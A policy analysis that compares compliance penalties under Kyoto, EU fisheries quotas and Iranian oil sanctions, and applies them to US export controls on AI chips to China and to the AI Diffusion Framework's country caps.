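The committee appears never to have made the 1.3 deduction. One reason is that countries over their limits could buy surplus allowances from others. Carbon Market Watch puts the surplus from the first period at over 13 billion tonnes, 5.8 billion of it Russia's. The apparent lack of deductions is therefore weak evidence that the penalty deterred anyone.

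The committee did use a smaller penalty under Kyoto, which was to suspend a country's right to trade allowances. Under rules set out in the UNFCCC's *Compendium of draft decisions forwarded for adoption* (2005), a country had to keep proper emissions accounts to trade. The enforcement branch took up the cases of Greece and Canada in 2008 (UNFCCC, 2008). Greece lost its trading rights in April over faults in its accounting system and regained them in November after fixing the faults. The branch dropped Canada's case once the country had a working registry. A quick, reversible suspension seems to have worked well for a lapse that Greece gained little from and could fix in months.

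### EU fisheries: multipliers that the Commission applies every year

The European Union sets annual catch limits for many fish stocks and divides them among its member countries. When a country exceeds its quota, the European Commission, the EU's executive, multiplies the excess by a factor that depends on how far the country went over, then deducts the result from the country's later quotas. The European Union (2024) sets the factors in Article 105 of its fisheries control regulation.

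| Catch above the permitted amount | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.0 |
| Over 10% and up to 20% | 1.2 |
| Over 20% and up to 40% | 1.4 |
| Over 40% and up to 50% | 1.8 |
| Over 50% | 2.0 |

A further multiplier of 1.5 applies to overfishing above 10% if the country has repeatedly overfished the stock in the previous two years, if the overfishing seriously threatens the stock, or if the stock is under a long-term management plan. For an excess of 100 tonnes or less, the table's multiplier is always 1.0, but the extra 1.5 can still apply.

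For example, Ireland was allowed to land 335.5 tonnes of herring from waters to the west and north-west of Scotland in 2024, and its boats caught 612.1 tonnes. The excess was 276.5 tonnes, or 82%, so the multiplier was 2.0. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2158* (2025) deducted 553.1 tonnes, more than Ireland's permitted catch for 2024. If a deduction exceeds the quota available in a year, the Commission carries the rest forward.

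The multiplier applies to the whole excess, not just the part in the highest band, so the penalty jumps sharply between bands. A country with a limit of 1,000 tonnes that catches 1,400 loses 560 tonnes of quota. If it catches ten tonnes more, it loses 738 tonnes, an increase of 178.

Suppose a tonne of fish is worth the same this year and next. A country that overfishes gains its excess catch, but loses that excess times the multiplier, m, if it is caught and punished. By the condition in the previous section, the penalty deters cheating only if the combined chance of detection and punishment is above 1/m. That chance has to be above 50% for a multiplier of 2, above a third for the maximum of 3 (a factor of 2.0 times the extra 1.5), and above about 77% for Kyoto's 1.3. A multiplier of 1.0 never deters, because even a country that is certain to be caught only has to give the fish back later.

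Quotas on computing power would need higher multipliers for deductions than fishing quotas do. If a unit of computing power lost value as quickly as Nvidia's best chips improve, the supplier would have to cut the following year's quota by about 1.6 units just to cancel the gain from one extra unit today.

The EU's deduction is routine, unlike Kyoto's. The 2025 regulation made 26 deductions from that year's quotas, spread over eight countries. Most were repayments without penalty. Only the Irish herring case had a multiplier above 1.0 from the table, and six others had the extra 1.5 multiplier, usually on small amounts. Spain, for example, exceeded its haddock limit in Norwegian waters by 8.3 tonnes and lost 12.5 tonnes of quota, because it had overfished there three years in a row.

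Such repetition suggests that the deductions don't always change behavior. Spain's quota for sole in the Bay of Biscay is a more extreme case. Spanish boats were allowed to land 5 tonnes in 2024 and caught 13.9. With the extra multiplier and an unpaid balance from earlier years, Spain's debt reached 32.9 tonnes, more than six years of quota at the 2024 level. Adding to a debt that large is not much of a threat. But these amounts are tiny, and Spain may not have thought them worth policing.

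The Commission can soften or redirect a deduction. Germany asked to spread a debt of 21.3 tonnes over three years. The Commission agreed, because the fish are caught along with other species and a sudden loss of quota would have stopped boats from catching those too. If a country has no quota left for the stock it overfished, the Commission can deduct from another stock in the same area or of the same commercial value. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/890* made deductions of this kind in April 2026. Similarly, a chip supplier could withhold other goods, such as chipmaking equipment, from a country that no longer wanted its chips.

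This system relies on catch figures that countries report themselves. A country that hides its overfishing avoids the penalty, so a higher multiplier also gives it more reason to hide it. Penalties are also slow. The regulation on overfishing in 2024 is dated 24 October 2025, when most of the 2025 season was over.

The current text, which the European Union has applied since 10 January 2026, keeps the multipliers. The Commission must now consult the country before making a deduction. Where an international fisheries agreement has its own multiplier, the higher of the two applies. If one member's overfishing shrinks the EU's share under such an agreement, members that stayed within their quotas get back the quota they lost.

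Article 107 may be a better model for tampering than Article 105. It covers countries that break fishing rules in ways that endanger a stock, where there may be no excess tonnage to multiply. The European Commission must first give the country a chance to show that fishing can safely continue. Any deduction must then be proportionate, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 404/2011* (2011) ties it to the extent and nature of the violation. This gives the regulator more flexibility, but a government can no longer calculate in advance how large the deduction will be.

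### Iranian oil: a severe threat and gradual demands

The sanctions on Iranian oil made demands in steps, backed by an all-or-nothing penalty. Under a US law passed at the end of 2011, foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil could lose access to the American banking system. A country's banks got a renewable 180-day exemption if the country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude. Congress didn't say what percentage counted as significant, so the State Department could bargain over it.

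The first exemptions from US sanctions on buyers of Iranian oil went to Japan and ten EU countries in March 2012, according to the Iran Primer's *U.S.: 11 Nations Reduce Iran Oil Purchases*. Washington gave up nothing by exempting the European countries, because the EU had already voted in January to stop buying, as Iran Times' *US drops sanctions for 11 of 24 nations that bought Iranian crude* reports. Seven more economies, including India and South Korea, qualified on 11 June.

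China, the largest buyer, was missing from the June list (The Washington Times, 2012). It got its exemption on 28 June, the day the sanctions took legal effect. In all, 20 economies were exempt (Clinton, 2012, *Statement by Secretary Clinton Regarding Significant Reduction of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases*). The deadline may have pushed China into real cuts, or the US may have been unwilling to sanction the banks of such a large trading partner and accepted whatever cuts China had made.

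To renew an exemption, a buyer had to keep cutting its purchases of Iranian crude. According to *Regarding Significant Reductions of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases* (Kerry, 2013), nine economies qualified again in June 2013 because they had made further significant reductions or had reached zero and stayed there. If each review had required a 15% cut, a buyer would have been down to about half its original purchases after four reviews.

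Purchases of Iranian oil fell. The Iran Primer (2013) reports that Japan's imports in June 2013 were 38.1% lower than a year earlier. Iran's oil production in September and October 2012 was a million barrels a day lower than in the same months of 2011, which *Statement by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on Iranian Oil Purchases* cited as a sign of success. The EU's own embargo accounts for some of the drop in production, so we can't tell how much the exemptions contributed.

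All 20 economies still had their exemptions in September 2013, so the US had not yet used the penalty against any of them under this rule. This is consistent with a credible threat, but also with US reluctance to carry it out.

The US brought the exemptions back for eight buyers in November 2018, then ended them all in May 2019, even for buyers that had cut their purchases. A government has less reason to cut its purchases if it expects to lose its exemption anyway.

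For chips, the equivalent would be to threaten a total cutoff and suspend it for six months at a time, as long as the country made measurable progress in repairing or returning tampered chips. The supplier would not need to design a scale of penalties, but the approach depends on its willingness to carry out the cutoff, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

### What international law requires

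The law of countermeasures covers cases where one state responds to another's breach by breaking an obligation of its own. Its main statement is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was. It must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. As far as possible, the responding state should choose a measure that lets it resume its own obligations afterwards, and it must end the measure once the other state complies. Before acting, it must normally ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate.

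In 1997, the International Court of Justice applied the proportionality rule to a cut in supply. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting 80 to 90% of the river's water on the shared stretch for its own use. The court found that Hungary had broken the project's treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

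Hungary had a right to that water, but a country usually has no right to buy another country's chips. If the supplier owes the buyer nothing, refusing to sell is an unfriendly but lawful act (retorsion), and the rule on proportionate countermeasures doesn't apply. It would apply if the supplier had promised a certain number of chips in a treaty, or if cutting them off broke a trade agreement and no exception covered it. The buyer's state must also have broken an international obligation, so tampering that only violates a company's purchase contract would not be enough.

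A supplier that wants other countries to accept governed chips might follow the same principles voluntarily. A temporary cut in deliveries fits them easily, but a permanent ban is harder to justify because it leaves the buyer no way to restore supply by complying.

### Comparing the four regimes

| Regime | Who measured compliance? | Could the target leave? | Did anyone apply the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
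| US computer exports | Exporters kept records, and US officials inspected when the buyer's government let them | Partly, by clustering uncontrolled machines | Not to a country's supply; the ceilings rose |
| Kyoto Protocol | Countries counted their own emissions, and UN reviewers checked | Yes, with a year's notice | Trading suspensions yes, the 1.3 deduction apparently never |
| EU fisheries | Countries declared their own catches to the Commission | Only by leaving the EU | Yes, every year |
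| Iranian oil | The US government judged each buyer's purchases | Only by risking its banks' access to the US | Not against the 20 exempt economies by September 2013 |

The EU is the only one of the four that regularly cuts quotas. Its penalties are small, and the regulation obliges the Commission to impose them, so nobody has to decide each time whether a penalty is worth a dispute with a member state such as Spain. This fits the argument that suppliers will impose mild penalties more readily than severe ones. But the EU also has common courts and a single market that its members are reluctant to lose, and a chip supplier and its customers have nothing similar. The sums at stake are also much lower than the billions Canada faced when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

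Compliance was easiest to measure where there was something to count. Oil cargoes are hard to hide and several parties keep records of them, so a buyer couldn't easily exaggerate its cuts. Tampering is more like the use of a computer in a Chinese laboratory, which the US could check only if it was allowed inside. A supplier that needs the buyer's permission to inspect must be able to penalize refusal as well as tampering. In the 1990s the US had a proposal to penalize refusal but didn't adopt it.

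Chip suppliers have one advantage over the designers of Kyoto. A country's future emissions allowance depended on its own consent, so it could escape a deduction from that allowance by refusing a new limit. Chips belong to the supplier until it ships them, so a country that leaves a chip agreement loses the deliveries the supplier was threatening to cut, unless it can buy comparable chips from someone else.

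## What have caps on chip performance achieved?

Since October 2022, the United States has capped the performance of AI chips that can be exported to China. Like the 1990s ceilings on computer performance, these caps apply to each chip, and until January 2026 they didn't limit how many permitted chips a Chinese company could buy. They are standing restrictions rather than penalties, since the US didn't impose them for a particular violation and hasn't named any conduct that would end them.

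An AI chip's usefulness depends largely on how fast it does arithmetic, reads its own memory (memory bandwidth), and exchanges data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). Each US rule limited only some of these speeds, and Nvidia then offered China chips that were slow on those measures but fast on the others.

| Date | What the US limited | What it left free | Nvidia's main chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|
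| October 2022 | Fast arithmetic combined with fast links | Fast arithmetic with slower links | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic, in total and per square millimetre | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth at the H20's level | Weak arithmetic with slower memory | RTX Pro 6000D |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth, at a much higher level | Interconnect bandwidth and memory size | H200 |

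### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and had an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia cut the bandwidth to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 could therefore keep the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the performance threshold.

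The caps focused on the links between chips because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave the chips waiting for each other, but they slow a small job that fits on a few chips much less.

The Chinese company DeepSeek worked around the slower links. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in a technical report in December 2024. V3 contains many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so a lot of data has to move between chips. DeepSeek's engineers sent each piece of text to at most four machines, scheduled transfers to run during calculations, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15%) for communication. They would have needed some of these units for communication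 even with H100s. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months.

The 2022 cap left DeepSeek with somewhat less computing power and a lot more engineering to do, but it did not keep the company from training V3, a leading model. V3 is weaker evidence about later caps, because the US had ended H800 sales in October 2023, 14 months before the model came out, and DeepSeek was using chips it already had.

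### Weak arithmetic and fast memory: the H20

In October 2023 BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth as a test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Milder controls began at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

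Nvidia's main response was the H20, which scores 2,368. It uses the same silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but with fewer working cores, so its density is 2.9. The density limit of 3.2 made this wasteful design necessary, because a chip with the H20's score needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under it. That is nearly as much silicon as an H100 uses, for 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

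But the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This matters most for inference, running a finished model. To write each new word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic starts to matter.

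A performance cap without a quantity limit works a bit like a price increase. A developer that wants the arithmetic performance of one H100 can buy about seven H20s instead. If an H20 costs half as much as an H100, the seven cost more than three times as much, before counting the extra electricity and networking. The cap can make training much more expensive, but it does not limit how much computing power a rich buyer can assemble.

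### The halt and reopening in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which BIS had capped in 2023. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips and supplies it could no longer use. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as leverage in the US-China tariff dispute.

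BIS granted a licence in July, and the following month the US agreed to the 15% charge on sales. By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 and in September effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer Nvidia chip for China with slower memory. The same month, China's competition authority announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval. Those terms require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, a requirement that may help them stockpile before new controls take effect.

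This is the closest the US has come to using chip supply to China as a short-term threat, but it is a weak precedent for a tampering penalty. China hadn't broken a condition attached to the chips, and the US resumed sales on condition of a payment by Nvidia rather than a change in how Chinese companies used them. The episode shows that the US can stop sales of a product almost immediately, at some cost to its own chip industry.

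### The January 2026 rule

The policy that opened case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau took effect on 15 January 2026. Its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has about 20,900 TPP. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, with 15,800 TPP, the same as the H100, and 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Exporters must also declare a chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory size and peak power, but BIS set no maximum for these. The H200's interconnect runs at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the H800's.

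The milder policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the US first to qualify for it. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia.

In the US, an independent laboratory has to confirm the performance of every shipment, though it may test a sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the US and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses access to the milder policy until it finds another laboratory. These tests guard against chips more powerful than declared, but they can't establish who will use the chips after delivery.

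BIS relies on customer checks for that. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen people who use the chips over a network. It must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A cloud company that buys the chips needs permission from BIS to pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users. Most of this depends on information from the buyer, and BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

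Exporters also have to show that the sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

### How the 50% limit works

If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American users, the 50% limit lets it send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would total about 7.9 billion TPP, whereas the AI Diffusion Framework would have allocated a typical middle-tier country about 790 million. China could therefore get about ten times as much computing power as a country that the US considered less of a threat, although each sale would still need a licence.

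A fixed cap of 500,000 chips on sales to China stays the same however many chips American companies buy, so the American lead can grow without limit. A 50% ratio lets exports grow with US sales, allowing one more chip to be sold to China for every two more sold in the US. This also gives the seller a reason to promote its chips in the US, perhaps at a discount, so that it can export more.

The limit applies to each product separately, so China could get much less than half as much computing power as the US. Suppose American customers buy a million H200s and four million newer chips that are 3.5 times as powerful and that BIS still refuses to license for China. They would get 15 million H100-equivalents in total, and China's 500,000 H200s would be about 3% of that.

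The binding text also makes the ratio cumulative, counting American shipments from the product's launch up to the licence application. It compares total TPP rather than numbers of chips, but the ratio is the same either way for a single product. Suppose Nvidia ships 600,000 H200s to American customers in the first year, 300,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, as buyers move to newer chips. The ceiling on total shipments to China is then 300,000 after the first year, 450,000 after the second and 500,000 after the third.

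Once American customers stop buying the H200, the ceiling on sales to China stops rising and the ratio becomes a fixed cap. Nvidia could start again with a newer chip that met the performance limits. But BIS's summary restricts the rule to chips that were already on sale in the US in January 2026, a condition that the binding text doesn't repeat. The ratio alone would also rule out a chip made only for China, like the H20, because sales to China are capped at half of American sales and such a chip would have none.

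### The 25% tariff and its legal problems

In December 2025, President Trump announced a 25% fee on H200 sales. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the US from Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines three possible legal problems with this arrangement.

The tariff rests on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepts that this can include charging duties. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and many other domestic uses, so it is unclear whether any chip that stays in the country would be taxed. Critics can argue that the purpose is to charge for export permission rather than to reduce imports. Defenders can reply that a company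 could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the US, a change the law is meant to encourage.

The ban on licence fees covers any fee charged "in connection with" an application. Opponents of the tariff can point out that it came out at almost the same time as the new licence policy and covers the same chips. Supporters can say it is an import duty under a separate law and wouldn't apply to American-made chips sold to China. No court seems to have interpreted the fee ban, so it is hard to predict who would win.

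The Supreme Court has used the constitutional ban on export taxes to strike down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exported goods, but it allows general taxes that also affect exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. The chip tariff looks less like a general tax because it has many domestic exemptions.

If a supplier wants to use supply as a penalty, these problems matter mainly when the penalty is a charge. BIS can refuse a licence or approve a smaller quantity without tariff powers.

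### How many H200s have reached China?

Chinese companies have received far fewer of Nvidia's H200 chips than the US has approved. By May 2026 the US had cleared about ten companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". A unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and two other firms got approval that month.

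According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent then received larger shipments last summer, of about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of the 100,000 that the US allowed each company to buy. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic ones.

That left very few places to put the H200s. The US still presumes it will deny export licences for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries, and the Chinese government doesn't want the chips on the mainland. Hong Kong avoids both problems because the US treats it as part of China for export controls, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were there by early November. If Nvidia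 exported all of them under the January rule, its American customers must have received at least 1.2 million.

Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

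On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after BIS filed its new rule on remote access and less than a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, so we can't infer the cause from the timing alone.

We therefore can't yet judge how well the 50% limit works. For most of 2026, Chinese import policy appears to have kept far more H200s out of mainland China than the US limit did.

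### How much of the US-China gap comes from the caps?

A performance cap most directly affects which chips a country can buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the most powerful controlled chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the best one available to China under the old policy, and that the 2026 change could shrink this to 3.54 times. The ratio between the two figures matches the step from the H20 to the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP. These figures compare single chips, so they don't measure how much computing power each country has.

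*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of total computing power in each country. It found about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the US and 15% in China. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their systems, so the true ratio between the US and China could be quite different from five to one.

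The gap between Chinese and American AI models seems narrower than the gap in computing power. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A developer with much less computing power can stay close behind by concentrating its chips on one training run and learning from methods that others have published. The shortage may instead limit how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve.

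The performance caps do not explain all of either gap. The caps limit China's chip imports, but the US also holds back Chinese production by restricting sales of chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese AI chips need. American companies also have more money to spend on data centres, so there would probably be some gap even without controls.

Chinese companies have also had access to better chips through smuggling and data centres abroad, which makes the caps look less effective than they otherwise might. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. If a Chinese company trained a model on powerful chips in Malaysia, its success is little evidence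 of what it could have done with H20s.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement supports the view that the controls as a whole constrained even a company that coped with them unusually well, but it doesn't show how much of the constraint came from the performance limits.

### Do capped chips keep China dependent or help it catch up?

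Supporters of selling capped chips argue that the sales keep Chinese developers tied to American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. If developers can buy a decent Nvidia chip, they have less reason to switch, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers whose money and feedback would help them improve. Huang, who lobbied for the H200 sales, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the US, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. In May 2025 he said Nvidia had lost nearly half its market share in China because of the restrictions.

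Opponents argue that the chips would help China now, when its own factories can't make enough. The Congressional Research Service adds that China already had a policy of technological self-reliance and tends to shut foreign companies out as its own firms improve. If so, American sales would give China computing power when it most needs it, without making it dependent on American chips in the long run.

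A lot depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or production capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want a million H100-equivalents this year and domestic factories can make 200,000. If the companies import 500,000, they will still buy every domestic chip, and the imports will add to China's computing power. Imports would take sales from domestic chipmakers only above 800,000. Chinese capacity was around 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, so the chipmakers seem to be short of capacity for now, which favours the opponents. But investors in new factories look several years ahead, and the prospect of large Nvidia imports could discourage them even if every domestic chip sells today.

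China's behaviour is evidence for both sides. Its government is holding back H200 imports even though Chinese companies want the chips, so it seems to believe that they would hurt domestic chipmakers. This supports the idea that sales could slow China's move to its own chips. However, it also shows that the US can't create dependence just by offering to sell. And it weakens chip supply as a source of leverage, because a threat to stop H200 sales would put little pressure on the Chinese government while it is turning most of the chips away itself.

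## How did the AI Diffusion Framework set country caps?

The AI Diffusion Framework applied to most of the world and limited the quantity of chips rather than the performance of each one. It capped total computing power for each country in its middle tier, but governments and companies could raise or avoid the cap by meeting conditions set by the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but before that date the bureau announced that it was rescinding the framework.

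### What the caps were for

BIS wanted to keep the most advanced AI models, and the means to build them, away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In its earlier controls, BIS had treated even small numbers of chips in those countries as a danger, and the framework dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. By limiting big clusters of chips, BIS hoped to influence who trained the most advanced models, and where.

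BIS had two main worries about clusters abroad. One was that chips would move on to China, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought them through foreign subsidiaries. The other was that someone would steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, and could then run the model without training it. The framework therefore also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

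In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for CSIS, Harithas (2025) sees the caps as an admission that the US could not police every sale. With fewer spare chips in the world, fewer could leak to China.

But BIS wanted the trade to continue. American companies needed sites abroad for their data centres, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". BIS expected the caps to let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier, which it put at 10²⁶ training operations, about ten times Harithas's estimate for GPT-4.

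### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | The US and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, and usually no licence for companies based there |
| Middle tier | Everyone else, around 150 countries | A cap on total computing power |
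| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Harithas also includes Myanmar.

A company in a top-tier country could import chips without a licence only if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in a top-tier country, so a Singaporean company could not avoid the licence requirement by opening a German subsidiary.

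Several close American allies were in the middle tier, including NATO members Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece, as well as Israel and Singapore, which have long-standing security ties with Washington.

BIS required top-tier countries to have government measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further interests the country shared with the US. It did not explain its decisions country by country. Harithas infers that Washington wanted partners whose export controls worked like its own, and that it saw Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. Harithas also suggests that India was left out of the top tier because of its history of non-alignment, Switzerland because of its neutrality, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they are outside Western intelligence-sharing.

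These explanations are plausible but don't explain every case. Ireland is neutral too, and it was in the top tier.

### The arithmetic of the cap

Each middle-tier country could receive 790,000,000 TPP of licensed chips between 2025 and the end of 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is 50,000 H100-equivalents.

IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank, suggests that the cap might cover only about 25,000 H100s, compared with 50,000 in the White House's conversion. The lower figure comes from using the chip's speed with sparsity, which TPP excludes.

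The cap applied to the three-year total, so a country that received licences for 30,000 H100s in 2025 and 20,000 in 2026 would get no more through ordinary licences in 2027. Chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count. Neither did chips that later broke down or left the country, so a country could replace them.

BIS planned to publish each country's running total online. It would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse further ones. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. The shorter term and the purchase-order requirement would together have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap without buying the chips.

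Every middle-tier country had the same cap, whatever its size. The cap allowed India, with over 1.4 billion people, to import as much computing power as Malta, with about half a million.

Most countries were unlikely to buy as many chips as the cap allowed. Harithas estimates that 50,000 H100s, the full cap, would cost roughly $1.25 billion. India was planning a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which would have used a fifth of its cap if they were all H100s. The cap mattered most to the few countries with large plans for data centres, such as Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

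The cap may not have been low enough to keep a country behind the frontier. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of that rate would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. A single buyer with a country's whole allocation could have trained a model at the threshold. In practice, many buyers would probably have shared the chips, and BIS could have attached conditions to their licences.

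A government could double its country's cap to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by signing an agreement with the US. According to the White House, these agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the US. BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy of the relevant page, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), shows the list was still empty in July 2025. By then the US government had announced it would drop the framework, so other governments had little reason to sign.

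### Small orders

Small purchases did not count towards the cap and needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed a recipient to import up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

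BIS counted all purchases under the same ultimate parent company together, so a group with ten subsidiaries had only one allowance. The exporter had to ship directly to the recipient, not through a distributor, and send BIS the recipient's statement that it had not used up its allowance. For a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance.

This allowance had no country-wide limit. A single university could import about 5,100 H100s over the three years without using any of its country's cap.

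Chips that companies needed to develop, make or store chips and computers didn't count toward the caps either. BIS added this exemption to avoid disrupting factories in countries such as Malaysia, where companies handle chips that will end up elsewhere.

### Companies based in the top tier

Large companies could avoid the country caps if BIS approved them in advance as validated end users. One of the two versions of this status, the universal validated end user, let a company build data centres in any country not under embargo with a single approval. Only companies based in top-tier countries could apply for it. They faced limits on where they could keep their AI computing power instead of a fixed number of chips.

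| Limit | Companies it bound |
|---|---|
| At least 75% in the top tier | Every universal validated end user |
| At most 7% in any one middle-tier country | Every universal validated end user |
| At least 50% in the United States | Only those based in the United States |

Harithas describes all three as limits on American companies, but a French or Japanese company with this status would also have had to meet the 75% and 7% limits.

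An American cloud company that owns two million H100-equivalents, counting those of its parents and subsidiaries, must keep at least one million in the US. It can put up to 500,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 140,000 in any one country. The 140,000 limit is nearly three times a country's cap, and the company's chips don't count towards that cap.

The same percentages let a small company place far fewer chips. A European company with 10,000 H100-equivalents could place only 700 in Malaysia, fewer than the small-order exemption would allow.

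These limits would probably not have forced companies to move much computing power at first. Harithas cites industry data showing that over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the US and more than three-quarters was in the top tier. The limits would have affected new construction more, because a company would have had to place 93 chips elsewhere for every seven it placed in Malaysia.

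The rule was unclear about whether the country caps applied to American companies that were not validated end users. Under one provision, BIS was to presume approval for any applicant based in the top tier, while another applied the country cap to all shipments to a middle-tier country. BIS's public guidance counted any licensed chips against the host country's cap unless the company was a validated end user.

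### Companies approved for one country

A national validated end user needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Companies based outside embargoed countries could apply. Each approved company had its own ceiling, which rose every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
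| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
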